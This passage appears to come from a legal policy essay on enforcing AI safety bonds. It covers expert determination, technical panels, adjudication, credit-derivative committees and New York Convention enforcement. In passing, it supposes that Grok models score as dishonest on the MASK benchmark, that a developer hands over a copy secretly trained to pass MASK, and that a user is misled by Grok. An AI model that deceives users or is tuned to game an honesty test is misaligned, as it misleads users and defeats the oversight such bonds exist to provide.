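Parties who want some protection against mistakes can make the decision binding except for "manifest error", but the exception is narrow. In the West Ham case, the club's parent company owed the stadium company a share of the gains if its shareholders sold their shares. An expert ruled that a share sale and an option to buy more shares were a single transaction, which added £3.6 million to the amount owed. The trial judge found two manifest errors. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2026 because the expert's reading was at least arguable, according to Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal finds no manifest error in expert determination* (2026). A manifest error has to be an oversight or blunder so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree about it, and Fenwick Elliott's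 *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* adds that a court will look for one only briefly.

The error must also affect the outcome. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld the decision of an accountant who had apparently confused two invoices, because the correct sum would have led to the same payment. An expert who accidentally swapped the digits of a 63% dishonesty rate and reported it as 36% would have made a manifest error. Counting too many evasive answers as lies would almost certainly not be a manifest error, even if most researchers thought the expert was wrong.

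Fraud is a ground for challenge whatever the contract provides. In Lord Denning's words, "Fraud or collusion unravels everything." Under Delaware law, the parties' conduct can also be a ground. In an earlier case that the Delaware Supreme Court quotes in Terrell, the judge would have set aside an appraisal if one party had deliberately given the appraiser false information. Deception by a party seems the more likely danger with a safety bond, because the developer supplies the model. If the charity discovered that the developer had handed over a copy secretly trained to do well on MASK, it could challenge the result even though the expert had done nothing wrong.

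The remaining ground is that the expert had no power to decide the dispute. In Barclays, the agreement purported to let the accountant make a final ruling on his own jurisdiction, but the Court of Appeal held that the final decision on jurisdiction is always the court's. It also declined to read the clause as generously as English judges read arbitration clauses. It reasoned that parties who sign an arbitration clause probably want one forum for everything, whereas parties who sign an expert clause have usually chosen an expert for some disputes and a court for the rest. The accountant could deal only with disputes about an allocation of profits, and since nobody had made an allocation yet, he had nothing to decide.

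Barclays went to court before any accountant started work. A developer could do the same by arguing that its new model falls outside the bond. English judges normally refuse to advise an expert in advance on how to decide a matter, but if it is fair and convenient, they will resolve a live dispute over whether she has authority to decide it. The bond should therefore define the covered models clearly enough to leave little room for dispute.

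### Can an expert decide questions of law?

The case for letting an expert interpret an agreement starts from freedom of contract. If two companies want an engineer to do it, a court has no obvious reason to stop them. English judges have some sympathy with this view. Mondaq's *An independent expert or an arbitrator* describes Wilky v London & Surrey, in which the judge thought that the meaning of an agreement was a less obvious subject for an expert but held the parties to their choice. The contract did not prevent them from appointing a lawyer as the expert.

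Fact and law are also hard to separate. To decide whether a contractor used reasonable skill and care, someone has to establish both what good contractors do and what the contract requires. Splitting these questions between an expert and a court may cost more than having either one decide both.

In Barclays, Lord Neuberger gave the main argument against letting an expert decide points of law with no recourse to the courts. He thought it questionable that parties would want this from an accountant or surveyor with no legal training, however important the point. English law allows a limited appeal on points of law even from arbitrators, who must hear argument from both sides. It would be odd if an expert, who may not hear any argument, had more power to decide the law. Some countries go further and recognise expert determination only for questions of fact, which is one reason to choose the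 governing law carefully.

English law is unsettled on whether a court can correct an expert's legal mistake. Lord Neuberger saw a "powerful argument" that it can, but the case did not require an answer and Lord Justice Thomas preferred to leave the point open. The West Ham ruling suggests that a court will let an expert's arguable reading of disputed contract terms stand if the parties have plainly given the expert the job of applying those terms and allowed challenges only for manifest error.

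Delaware courts defer less to an expert's interpretation of a contract. Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug company Kiromic, disputed whether a later agreement had cancelled his earlier stock options. The contract sent questions of interpretation to a committee of the company's own board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee decided for the company and gave no reasons. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that the committee should interpret the contract first, but ordered the lower court to make its own interpretation without deferring to the committee. An appraiser's valuation would have received much more deference.

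That distinction seems sensible for safety bonds. A judge has no particular reason to think she can run MASK better than a researcher can, or to defer to a researcher on what a contract means. But applying a bond's most important terms may take both technical and legal skill.

### A score and an "adequate" safeguard

A benchmark score resembles the accountant's revenue figure in Georgia Security, though accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue and AI evaluators have few for what counts as a lie. Someone must also decide which score the contract refers to, and a Delaware court treated a similar question as a legal one. Mondaq's *Calculation or interpretation* reports that two companies, Webata and 1WorldSync, disagreed about whether revenue from add-ons and "freemium" products fell within a contractual definition, and the judge would not leave this to the accountants.

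Suppose the developer had promised to use "adequate" safeguards against theft of its model. In a telecommunications case that the Court of Appeal relied on in Barclays, Lord Hoffmann distinguished ambiguous terms from imprecise ones. An ambiguous term still has one correct meaning, and an expert who adopts another goes outside her authority. When a term is merely imprecise, the parties have left the expert to judge whether the facts meet it. "Adequate" is mostly imprecise, so an English court would probably not interfere just because it rated the developer's safeguards lower than the expert did.

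The bond's standard for safeguards may be ambiguous. It could require safeguards as good as those of other leading developers, or good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and a court could find that the expert applied the wrong standard. The bond should specify the standard and leave only its application to the expert.

A Delaware court might not let the expert rule on a promise of adequate safeguards. In Georgia Security, the judge kept for the court the question of a promise to use "commercially reasonable best efforts", which seems similar. The charity could answer that security is the expert's field, whereas managing a sales team was not the accountant's. The opinion quotes an earlier ruling that an expert is more likely to have power to interpret a term if it is close to her expertise. That is a decent argument, but the charity would do better to state in the bond that the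 expert can interpret the term.

Two competent specialists might reach opposite conclusions about whether the same safeguards are adequate, without either making a manifest error. So even if the decision is secure from challenge, whoever chooses the expert may in practice determine the result.

### One vague word

Suppose the bond puts this question to the expert:

> Under normal settings, was Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate on MASK 50% or higher?

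xAI's own scores were below 50% with reasoning and above it without, and the expert gets the same numbers. She decides that both settings are normal, that failing under either is enough, and that the answer is yes.

xAI need not dispute any of her measurements. It can argue that "normal" refers to the settings that most customers use, that most of them let the model reason, and that she measured the wrong thing, like the accountant who valued the wrong company. The charity would reply that "normal" is imprecise and so leaves the choice to her. It could cite the Nikko Hotels case, in which, as Estates Gazette reported, the tenants of a hotel challenged an expert's reading of "average room rate" in their rent formula. The judge there held that an expert who answers the right question in the wrong way still binds the parties. But Lord Neuberger later said that this could not safely be relied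 on. The charity might win, after a year or two in court over one adjective.

A better question would leave the word out:

> Run the attached version of MASK on the stored copy of Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning switched off and no added instructions. Is the dishonesty rate, scored by the attached method, 50% or higher?

This removes the argument about settings but creates more instructions for the expert to depart from. By the time of the dispute, for example, the owner of the AI model that reads the answers may have withdrawn it. If the expert used a replacement, xAI could raise the objection that succeeded in Veba Oil. The bond should therefore add that if part of the test is unavailable, the expert may use whatever she considers the closest substitute. "Closest" is vague too, but the parties would be asking for her judgment on a technical matter, and a court has much less reason to decide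 that matter itself.

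## What can a panel of technical specialists add?

Even a well-drafted question can leave an expert to choose the closest substitute for a missing part of a test. Another competent researcher might choose differently, and the choice may decide who gets $20 million. A panel makes the result less dependent on one person's judgment. It can also bring together the skills to run a benchmark, assess the security of a data centre and read a contract, since hardly anyone has all three.

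But the phrase "expert panel" only describes who decides. The contract determines what effect their decision has. Suppose three AI researchers conclude that Grok 4 Fast broke xAI's promise about MASK. If their opinion is advisory, xAI can ignore it, and the bank keeps holding the money until a tribunal or court rules. If it is provisionally binding, the bank pays the charity, but xAI can try to win the money back in arbitration. If it is final, xAI can challenge it only on narrow grounds, which depend on whether the contract makes the researchers experts or arbitrators. A bond that promised only "review by an independent expert panel" would leave the parties to argue about whether the review had any effect.

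### How much does a vote help?

Suppose that each of the three researchers, working independently, reaches the right answer 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$$

If three specialists each have a 20% chance of reaching the wrong answer, and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the risk to about 10%. This reduction depends heavily on independence. If all three use the same faulty method of scoring evasive answers, they will make the same mistake, and the vote will make it look better supported. A panel of three researchers who trained in the same laboratory may be little more reliable than one of them alone.

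The panel's accuracy also depends on its voting rule. If forfeiture requires all three votes, the same researchers will take the money from an innocent developer less than 1% of the time, but they will catch only 51% of real breaches. By majority vote, they would catch 90% and penalise an innocent developer 10% of the time. The main effect of requiring unanimity would be to let a developer keep the money in about half the cases where it broke its promise, though a developer negotiating its bond could easily present the requirement as a sign of rigour.

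The parties can soften this choice by deciding in advance what happens when the panel cannot agree. For example, they could refer a split vote to another decision-maker instead of letting the developer win. The derivatives market handles disagreement on its own panels this way.

### Dispute boards

The construction industry uses standing panels because delay on a building site is expensive. Disagreements about drawings and design changes come up throughout the work. UNCITRAL (2024) observes in the notes to its Model Clause on Adjudication that sending each one to full arbitration could interrupt work and payments long enough to destroy the project. A dispute board, often made up of three people, is already in place when a disagreement arises. Some boards only make recommendations, while others make decisions that the parties must obey unless an arbitral tribunal later decides otherwise.

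A board for a two-year AI bond could read the developer's test plans and watch some of the tests. It might be most useful before any breach. For example, in the six days between xAI's promise and its score for Grok Code Fast 1, the charity could have asked a board whether the limit on dishonesty covered coding models. xAI might have given the same answer as it did later, but the answer would have been easier to believe before the score was public.

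Supporters of dispute boards usually claim that they prevent disputes as well as decide them. UNCITRAL suggests that this effect may outweigh the cost of keeping a board, and says that in its experience most parties accept an adjudicator's decision without going on to arbitration. It gives no figures for either point. Even a very high settlement rate would be weak evidence that boards prevent disputes, because the parties choose whether to have a board, and those who choose one may have meant to cooperate anyway. Many disagreements on a building site are also so small that nobody would have arbitrated them. Researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without a board to find out how many disputes boards prevent.

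The claim is also difficult to apply to AI. A contractor may accept a decision it thinks is wrong because it has to work with the client for another year and wants the next contract, but a developer that has just forfeited $20 million to a charity has no such reason to accept the decision.

A standing board also costs money when nothing goes wrong. If three members each spent five days a quarter on the bond at $4,000 a day, they would cost $480,000 over two years, about four times what the arbitrators and the institution charged in the median London arbitration. A board that raised no objection to a test plan in March would find it awkward to rule in September that the plan was inadequate. It might also hear only the developer's account of the tests for months, because the charity would have nobody inside the developer, whereas the client's engineers on a building site can contradict the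 contractor.

### UNCITRAL's adjudication clause

Parties who don't want to pay for a standing board can appoint an adjudicator when a dispute arises. UNCITRAL's clause is meant to extend this procedure beyond construction to other contracts, including financial and supply contracts. It provides for a single adjudicator, though the parties could specify a panel of three. They can also change the default time limits.

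In the dispute over Grok 4 Fast, the charity would send xAI a request describing the dispute and the decision it wanted. Once either side had proposed an adjudicator, they would have seven days to agree. If they failed, either could ask the appointing authority to choose. The parties must name that authority in the contract. If they don't, UNCITRAL's clause on fast arbitration falls back on the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, but adjudication has no fallback, so a developer could block the process by never agreeing to anyone. The parties can also let the authority set the adjudicator's fee and terms, which removes another way to stall.

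The adjudicator consults both sides within three days of accepting the appointment. xAI has 14 days from the acceptance to respond, so its response can address points raised in the consultation. The adjudicator must decide within 30 days of the acceptance, or 60 in exceptional circumstances, and must give reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The adjudicator may hold a hearing or rely on documents but must treat the parties equally and give each a reasonable chance to present its case.

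xAI must then comply without delay. If it refuses, the charity can begin a compliance arbitration, in which the parties have seven days to agree on an arbitrator. The arbitrator consults them within seven days of being appointed and makes an award within 30 days of the appointment, or 60 at the outside. The award decides only whether xAI obeyed the adjudicator, and cannot reopen whether the adjudicator was right. xAI's one real defence is that the adjudicator was unfair, for example by refusing to look at its evidence. This extra step exists because the adjudicator's decision is binding only as a matter of contract, while the outcome of the compliance arbitration is an award that courts can enforce.

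If the money is already in escrow, the charity may not need compliance arbitration. The escrow agreement can direct the bank to pay when the adjudicator finds a breach, so payment doesn't depend on xAI. Compliance arbitration matters more when the developer has only promised to pay.

Either side can start a full arbitration on the same dispute at any point. The tribunal starts afresh and can hear new evidence and arguments, and the adjudicator's decision does not bind it. The two proceedings can run at the same time, although UNCITRAL offers optional wording to prevent that.

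The case for adjudication is that a hurried decision about a new kind of test may well be wrong, and adjudication leaves a way to correct it. The drawback is that adjudication gives only a provisional decision in 30 days, while UNCITRAL's clause on fast arbitration aims for a final one in 45. If xAI resisted at every stage, the adjudication and the compliance arbitration could take 60 days by the default limits, plus the time to make the appointments.

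The adjudicator can also decline all or part of a dispute. UNCITRAL mentions disputes too complex for the time available, and relief that nobody could reverse or compensate for with money. It also says a technical adjudicator may find a dispute unsuitable because it is mainly legal. This is awkward for an AI bond, because a machine-learning researcher might reasonably decline the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1, though a lawyer could have settled it quickly. The contract could let the appointing authority choose a lawyer or a researcher after reading the claim.

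A dispute over Grok 4 Fast would suit a technical adjudicator better. If the developer had kept a frozen copy of the model, a researcher could probably rerun the test within 30 days, though she would still have to decide which scores counted.

### Pay now, argue later

Construction lawyers sum up adjudication as "pay now, argue later". It protects subcontractors, who might go bankrupt before winning if they had to wait two years for payment. The charity does not need the forfeited money to keep a project going, and receiving it early could harm it. If the charity spent the $20 million on safety research and a tribunal reversed the decision 23 months later, it would owe money it no longer had, plus nearly $2 million in interest at 5%.

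UNCITRAL says an adjudicator may order the party receiving the money to provide security for its return, but advises care because this can defeat the purpose of keeping cash flowing. That concern hardly applies to a safety bond, and the easiest security is to leave the money with the bank. After a finding of breach, the bank could move the money to a second escrow account and release it to the charity if xAI did not start an arbitration within, say, 60 days. If xAI did start one and won, it would get the money back with any interest earned.

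The contract needs this kind of deadline because UNCITRAL's clause has none. Some contracts make an adjudicator's decision final unless a party objects in time, but under UNCITRAL's clause, finality depends on the general time limits for lawsuits. In England the limit for an ordinary contract claim is six years, so a charity could be unsure for that long whether it can spend the money.

With the second escrow account, the charity gets nothing until the argument is over, but the finding still changes who has to act. Before the finding, the charity must bring the claim, pay its share of the fees and put up with any delay; afterwards, xAI must do so if it wants its money back. This is a considerable advantage for a beneficiary with a small budget, and it would be larger if the contract also required xAI to prove that it had kept its promise. UNCITRAL's clause does not settle who must prove what,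 and in a fresh arbitration the charity might still have to prove the breach.

If a tribunal overturns an adjudicator's decision two years later, the developer can get its money back. But if the adjudicator publicly found that the developer had released a dishonest model, the reversal alone will not restore its reputation. A developer may therefore care more about keeping a provisional finding confidential than about temporarily losing the money.

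### The committees that decide credit events

In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular premium and the other compensates it if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy. As with a safety bond, money changes hands if a defined event has occurred, and somebody has to decide whether it has. Since 2009, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have made that decision. *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024), from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, explains that the market needed a single, standard way to decide. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), points out in *Strengthening DC Governance* that without one, clearing houses could not handle these contracts, because holders of identical swaps might get different answers.

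AI bonds would have a similar problem if they became common. If five developers posted bonds tied to the same benchmark, five tribunals might disagree about whether a modified version of the benchmark still counted. A single standing panel could decide that question for all five bonds.

*Taking a Look at the DCs* (O'Malia, 2024) describes the members of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees as firms from both sides of the market. The committees' 2020 *Determinations Committee Decision* lists votes by name, including those of banks such as Goldman Sachs and Barclays and investment firms such as Pimco and Elliott. Firms like these trade in credit markets, so some of them probably stand to gain or lose from the decision, a conflict that would normally require a judge to step aside.

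The committees rely on a high voting threshold instead. According to ISDA (2012), any decision that requires interpreting the contract definitions needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, which safeguards the process against both buyers and sellers of protection. Four members can therefore block a decision, but they can't win by doing so, because the question then goes to outside reviewers.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sets out how a committee selects outside reviewers. The committee keeps a list of potential reviewers, who are senior lawyers, judges or people with at least ten years' senior experience in relevant work. Nobody can join the list while working for a member firm, or within three years of leaving one. For each dispute, the committee can choose three reviewers from the list by unanimous vote. Otherwise it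 can exclude candidates by an 80% vote, and its secretary draws the remaining reviewers at random.

The secretary publishes the question, usually in a standard form. Members on each side appoint advocates, and no reviewer may speak to one side's advocate without giving the other side the chance to join. Written arguments are due within seven business days of the referral, and each brief may be at most twenty double-spaced pages. The reviewers may hear oral argument and must decide within five business days of the deadline for written arguments, for a planned total of 12 business days.

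The reviewers received their first question in almost a decade in late 2025. As Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) recounts, the packaging company Ardagh had agreed with its bondholders to exchange debt for shares and extend repayment dates. By 29 September enough of them had agreed to bind the rest, but the plan was still subject to conditions and was not completed until 12 November. The committee split over whether a restructuring had occurred before completion. A majority thought not. The three reviewers unanimously sided with the minority, holding that an agreement could bind all the bondholders before anyone carried it out. By one estimate the decision affected 1,100 contracts with a total face value of more than $3.5 billion, though the sums actually payable would have been smaller. (Jones Day represented the winning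 side.)

Under a simple majority rule, the committee's answer would have been no. The majority may have voted to benefit its own positions, but the question was also hard, with no settled authority in English law, and credit derivatives traders are not necessarily good at deciding when a contract has been formed. The long gap since the previous referral doesn't prove much about the members' impartiality either, since many credit events are as plain as a bankruptcy filing.

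The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 resembles Ardagh's in that the facts were public and the argument was about wording. Outside reviewers could probably have decided it in 12 business days, but that would not have been enough time to rerun a contested benchmark and hear both sides on the results.

Ardagh's case also suggests putting a lawyer on any technical panel. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees require at least one of the three reviewers to be an experienced lawyer or judge if the secretary draws any of them at random. But on an AI panel of two researchers and one lawyer, the researchers could outvote the lawyer on what the contract means. The bond could let the lawyer alone decide what the contract means and have all three vote on the measurements, though some questions, such as whether a modified MASK is still MASK, would not clearly belong to either category.

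The committees have been under reform since ISDA commissioned an independent review from the law firm Linklaters in 2023. The review recommended adding independent members, letting a simple majority refer complex questions to an independent panel, and setting up a separate governance body. BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reports broad market support for the governance body, more openness about decisions and up to three independent members. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a governance committee, which can change their rules but takes no part in their decisions, according to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*. ISDA had asked Linklaters not to examine the substance of past decisions (Linklaters, 2024), so the review does not show how often the committees decided correctly.

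Credit derivatives determinations committees normally take up a question only if at least one voting member agrees. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determination Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would require them to accept certain questions automatically, including those about companies whose swaps go through a clearing house. An AI safety panel needs a similar rule, or its members could spare a developer by declining to hear the claim.

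The draft would also have the committees publish the main reasons for their decisions, but without attributing views to members and normally without dissents. That may make members more candid, but it would also hide how close a decision was, and as Ardagh's case shows, the minority may have the better argument. Another proposal would let a committee amend some of the rules for a case already before it, by an 80% vote and usually after a week for public comment. A developer facing forfeiture could fairly object to judges who can change the procedure during the case.

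The biggest obstacle to copying the committees is that the interests on an AI panel would not balance. Every credit default swap has a buyer who gains from a credit event and a seller who loses. If AI developers sat on a panel that judged one another's bonds, a rival might welcome xAI's loss of $20 million, but the same strict reading would apply when its own model was in question. Nobody on the panel would have a steady interest in finding breaches unless beneficiaries had seats too. Without them, an 80% threshold would make it easy for the developers to prevent a finding, and the decision would depend on the outside reviewers.

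### The panel that was to verify AGI

The AI industry briefly had an expert panel of its own, at least on paper. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft long gave special treatment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this treatment to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived.

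OpenAI (2025) announced in October that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, what standard they would apply or how they would vote. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the lack of public criteria and independent oversight. The contract may have been more specific, since OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that its definition of AGI and its process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). But outsiders could not judge whether the panel was equipped to apply that definition.

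The choice of definition would have affected who belonged on the panel. Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants and financial analysts could assess that. Judging whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work would require labour economists as well as AI researchers, and they might disagree about what almost every word of that definition means.

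The panel seems never to have decided anything. In April 2026, six months after announcing it, OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service prompted the new talks, so the change is not evidence that the panel had failed. But the companies chose a date and a cap, which need no panel to interpret. A safety bond cannot rely on a date and a cap alone, because its payment has to depend on what the developer did.

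The arrangement would also have needed a different trigger to work for a bond. The panel was to act after OpenAI declared AGI, which made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration and Microsoft needed protection against a premature one. A developer with a bond does not want to declare that it broke its promise, so a panel that could act only on the developer's declaration might never meet. The beneficiary must therefore be able to ask the panel to decide whether the promise was broken.

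Finally, Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the clause because the contract was theirs to change. The developer and the beneficiary of a safety bond could do the same, even during a dispute, and the people the promise was meant to protect would have no say. The bond could prevent this by barring amendments that affect a claim already before the panel, and by requiring a third party, perhaps a regulator, to consent before the developer and beneficiary can remove the panel.

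## Where can the decision be enforced, and does the New York Convention help?

After a tribunal, an expert or a panel has ruled that xAI broke its promise, the charity still has to collect the $20 million. If the bank holds the money and accepts the ruling, a letter to the bank may be enough. If xAI has the money and refuses to pay, the charity needs a court, possibly one in another country. An arbitral award is then much more useful than an expert's decision, because the New York Convention obliges foreign courts to enforce it.

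That treaty, the New York Convention of 1958, had 172 parties in September 2026, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026). They include the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and nearly every other country where a large AI developer is likely to keep assets.

### What the treaty requires of courts

Under Article II, if one party goes to court over a dispute that a written arbitration agreement covers, the court must send both parties to arbitration when the other party asks. It can refuse only if it finds the agreement void, no longer in effect or impossible to carry out. A handbook for judges (International Council for Commercial Arbitration [ICCA], 2024) points out that courts do not do this on their own initiative. A charity that ignored xAI's lawsuit because the bond had an arbitration clause could therefore lose the case.

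Under Article III of the New York Convention, courts must recognise foreign awards as binding and enforce them. They use their own procedures but cannot impose much heavier conditions or higher fees than they do for domestic awards. An award is foreign if the arbitration's seat is in another country, wherever the arbitrators met. If the seat was London, an American court would treat the award as foreign even if every hearing took place in San Francisco.

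Article IV requires the charity to file the authenticated original of the award or a certified copy, the arbitration agreement in the same form, and translations if the court needs them. The drafters had paper documents in mind, and CPR's *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* explains that a court reading the article literally might not know what to do with an award that exists only as an electronic file. In July 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) adopted texts meant to remove that doubt, including a recommendation that courts should not refuse an award solely because it is electronic.

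The recommendation does not amend the treaty, and countries may still require paper. UNCITRAL's *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards* (2025), written while the texts were in draft, advises tribunals to ask the parties what courts in the likely places of enforcement require. A tribunal on a 45-day timetable will be tempted to sign only electronically, so the bond should require it to sign a paper original as well, which takes almost no extra effort.

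A court may refuse to enforce an award only on the seven grounds in Article V. Six of them, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a party's inability to present its case, are also grounds for setting an award aside under UNCITRAL's Model Law. The seventh is that the award is not yet binding, or that a court at the seat has suspended it or set it aside. The court can raise two of the seven itself: that its own law does not allow arbitration of this kind of dispute, and that enforcement would conflict with public policy. xAI would have to prove any of the other five. Because the two lists overlap, a losing developer may be able to make the same argument in two countries, but it cannot argue in either that the tribunal misread the promise or the benchmark.

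A developer's lawyers would probably be most tempted to resist enforcement on public policy grounds. Many legal systems refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and xAI could argue that it is being made to pay $20 million for a broken promise that caused the charity no loss. But it should make that argument to the tribunal. Once the tribunal has rejected it, a foreign court would have to find that enforcement offended something like a fundamental principle of justice, and a debatable view of contract law is unlikely to qualify. ICCA tells judges to read all seven grounds for refusing enforcement narrowly. One would expect this advice from a body that exists partly to promote arbitration, but it does follow from the treaty's purpose.

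A decision can count as an award without ending the case. If a tribunal made a final decision that the promise covered coding models but left the score for later, that ruling could qualify. In ICCA's view, an order to preserve a copy of the model during the case generally would not, because the tribunal can change it at any time, though some courts have disagreed. A charity dealing with a developer in another country therefore cannot count on the Convention to enforce such an order.

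### If the money is in escrow

Suppose the escrow agreement requires the bank to pay whichever side the award names. The charity sends the bank the award and the bank pays, so nobody has to enforce the award. An expert's signed decision could trigger payment just as well.

xAI could still try to stop the payment. It might sue at home for a ruling that the promise never covered coding models, hoping to get an answer before the arbitrators gave theirs. If the arbitration is foreign, Article II gives the charity a way to halt that suit. After the award, xAI might put the same argument to another court. The charity would then ask the court to recognise the award, which gives it much the same effect as a court judgment and should prevent xAI from arguing the point again. ICCA's handbook describes recognition as a shield and enforcement as a sword. With the money already in the bank, the charity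 needs only the shield.

The bank is the weak point because it may not have signed the arbitration agreement. If xAI sued to make the bank keep holding the money, the court might have no duty to send that dispute to arbitration. All three should therefore sign an escrow agreement with the same arbitration clause. Even then, the bank will obey a court order, whether or not the court should have made it. The parties should therefore choose a bank in a country whose courts reliably respect arbitration agreements, since xAI would ask those courts for the order.

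The Convention also leaves xAI free to ask the courts at the seat of arbitration to set the award aside. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, xAI would have three months to apply. The escrow agreement has to specify whether the bank pays at once or waits until that period has ended and any application has failed. Waiting is safer for the charity, as it is after an adjudicator's finding.

### If the developer has only promised to pay

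The Convention does far more for a charity that has only a promise of payment and no fund to draw on. The charity can ask the courts of any member state where xAI has assets to enforce the award. ICCA notes that enforcement is usually sought in the loser's home country, which puts a foreign winner before a local judge and tests the judge's impartiality.

Suppose the arbitration was seated in London, the charity is British and xAI's accounts are in the United States. The charity files its papers in an American court. xAI must prove one of the five grounds or persuade the court that one of the other two applies. If it fails, the court must enforce the award, and the charity can then collect like any other creditor, for example by having the court seize a bank account. If xAI has already asked the English courts to set the award aside, the American court may pause the case until they decide,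 and may require xAI to put up security in the meantime.

According to ICCA, most losing parties pay without enforcement proceedings. A large AI developer would have the usual reasons to pay, including avoiding the embarrassment of a safety charity seizing its accounts.

The New York Convention doesn't help if the company that signed the bond can't pay. A developer could have a subsidiary with few assets sign, and an award against the subsidiary would not normally bind the parent company. Courts sometimes extend an arbitration agreement to a company that never signed it, but the charity would have to litigate for that, so it should insist on the parent's signature. A developer could also run out of money during the two years or so that an ordinary arbitration takes, leaving the charity to claim alongside the other creditors. Holding the money in escrow largely avoids both problems, which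 is a stronger reason to fund the bond than anything in the law of enforcement.

### If the developer sues to get the money back

The bank may already have paid the charity when xAI sues for repayment. If the bank paid on an award, the charity again asks the court to recognise that award, and xAI's suit fails unless xAI proves one of the Article V grounds.

That defence becomes much weaker if a court at the seat sets the award aside after the bank has paid. Courts elsewhere may then refuse to recognise the award. xAI would still need an order for the charity to repay the money. The judgment setting the award aside might not include one, and the arbitration clause may send the repayment claim to a new tribunal.

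If the new tribunal ruled for xAI, the Convention would help xAI collect from the charity. It would also help if the charity had been paid after an adjudicator provisionally found a breach, and a tribunal later decided there was none. The Convention can be used against a charity that keeps its funds in a member state just as it can be used against the developer.

If the bank paid on an expert's decision, the charity has no award to show the court. It can argue only that the contract made the decision final, and xAI can challenge the decision on any ground the governing law allows. The charity would be better off if the bond also sent every other dispute to arbitration, because Article II would then apply to xAI's claim for repayment. The Convention would still not cover the expert's decision itself.

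### Bonds that the treaty may not cover

The analysis so far assumes that the Convention applies, but it may not cover a bond between an American developer and an American charity. The US statute implementing the Convention, as quoted by ICCA, excludes agreements and awards "entirely between citizens of the United States" unless the relationship involves property abroad, envisages performance or enforcement abroad, or has some other reasonable connection with a foreign country. For this purpose, a company is a US citizen if it is incorporated or has its principal place of business in the United States.

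Keeping the escrow account in London would probably satisfy the exception, since the money would be property abroad. Choosing London as the seat might not be enough, because any two Americans could do that in a purely domestic contract.

The exclusion does limited harm, because American courts would still apply the domestic part of the Federal Arbitration Act, which also requires them to send parties to arbitration and to confirm awards, subject to the short list of exceptions described earlier. The charity might lose the automatic access to federal courts that Convention cases have and end up in a state court. The exclusion also binds only American courts. If the arbitration was seated in New York and xAI moved its money to England, an English court would treat the award as foreign, regardless of the parties' nationality.

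A pledge to a charity may be harder to enforce under the Convention, which lets a state limit its application to relationships that its own law considers commercial. About a third of the parties have done so. *Contracting States*, a list from an online database on the treaty, shows that they include the United States, China and India, as well as Canada except for Quebec. The United Kingdom, France and Singapore have not set this limit.

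It is an open question whether an AI safety bond is commercial, and a losing developer would certainly raise it. The charity pays nothing, sells nothing and wants the money for a public purpose, so the bond looks rather like a conditional donation. But the developer would post the bond in the course of its business, probably to reassure customers and investors. ICCA urges courts to read "commercial" broadly, and the Model Law's examples of commercial relationships include financing, banking, insurance and consulting. A court could well find a bond close enough to these to qualify.

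The parties could improve the charity's position by giving it commercial work. For example, the developer might pay it to monitor the tests and report on them, with the bond as one term of that contract. A clause stating that the relationship is commercial would also help a little, although a court would not have to accept it. However, the fee would make the charity financially dependent on the company it is supposed to accuse.

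The Convention also does not help people outside the agreement. A user whom Grok misled could not claim on the bond or enforce the charity's award unless the agreement and its governing law gave her that right. If the charity settled for a small sum or never brought a claim, the public could not use the Convention to bring the claim instead. If the tribunal cleared xAI, the award would not ordinarily stop a user or a regulator from suing over the same model.

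### Bonds required by law

A legislature could require every developer of a large model to post $20 million before release and give a regulator the power to declare the money forfeited. The Convention would have almost no role there, because arbitration depends on the parties' agreement, and a developer that pays a deposit because the law requires it has not agreed to arbitrate. The developer would instead challenge the regulator's decision under the rules for challenging official acts.

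The statute might instead require the regulator to ask a court to order forfeiture. In some countries the constitution may require this, if it treats the forfeiture as a punishment that only a court can impose. A private tribunal's decision could not replace the court's order, even if the bond said it could, so whoever drafts the bond needs to read the statute before choosing a forum.

A third design would have the statute require developers to sign a bond agreement with an arbitration clause. This would produce an agreement and eventually an award. But the developer could argue that it never truly consented, that a duty imposed by statute is not a commercial relationship, or that the law of the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of public penalties. These arguments might all fail, but a regulator would not want to test them in a foreign court. Courts are also generally reluctant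 to collect penalties for another country's government, whatever form the decision takes. A bond required by law should therefore be held in cash or backed by a guarantee from a local bank, so that the money does not have to be collected abroad.

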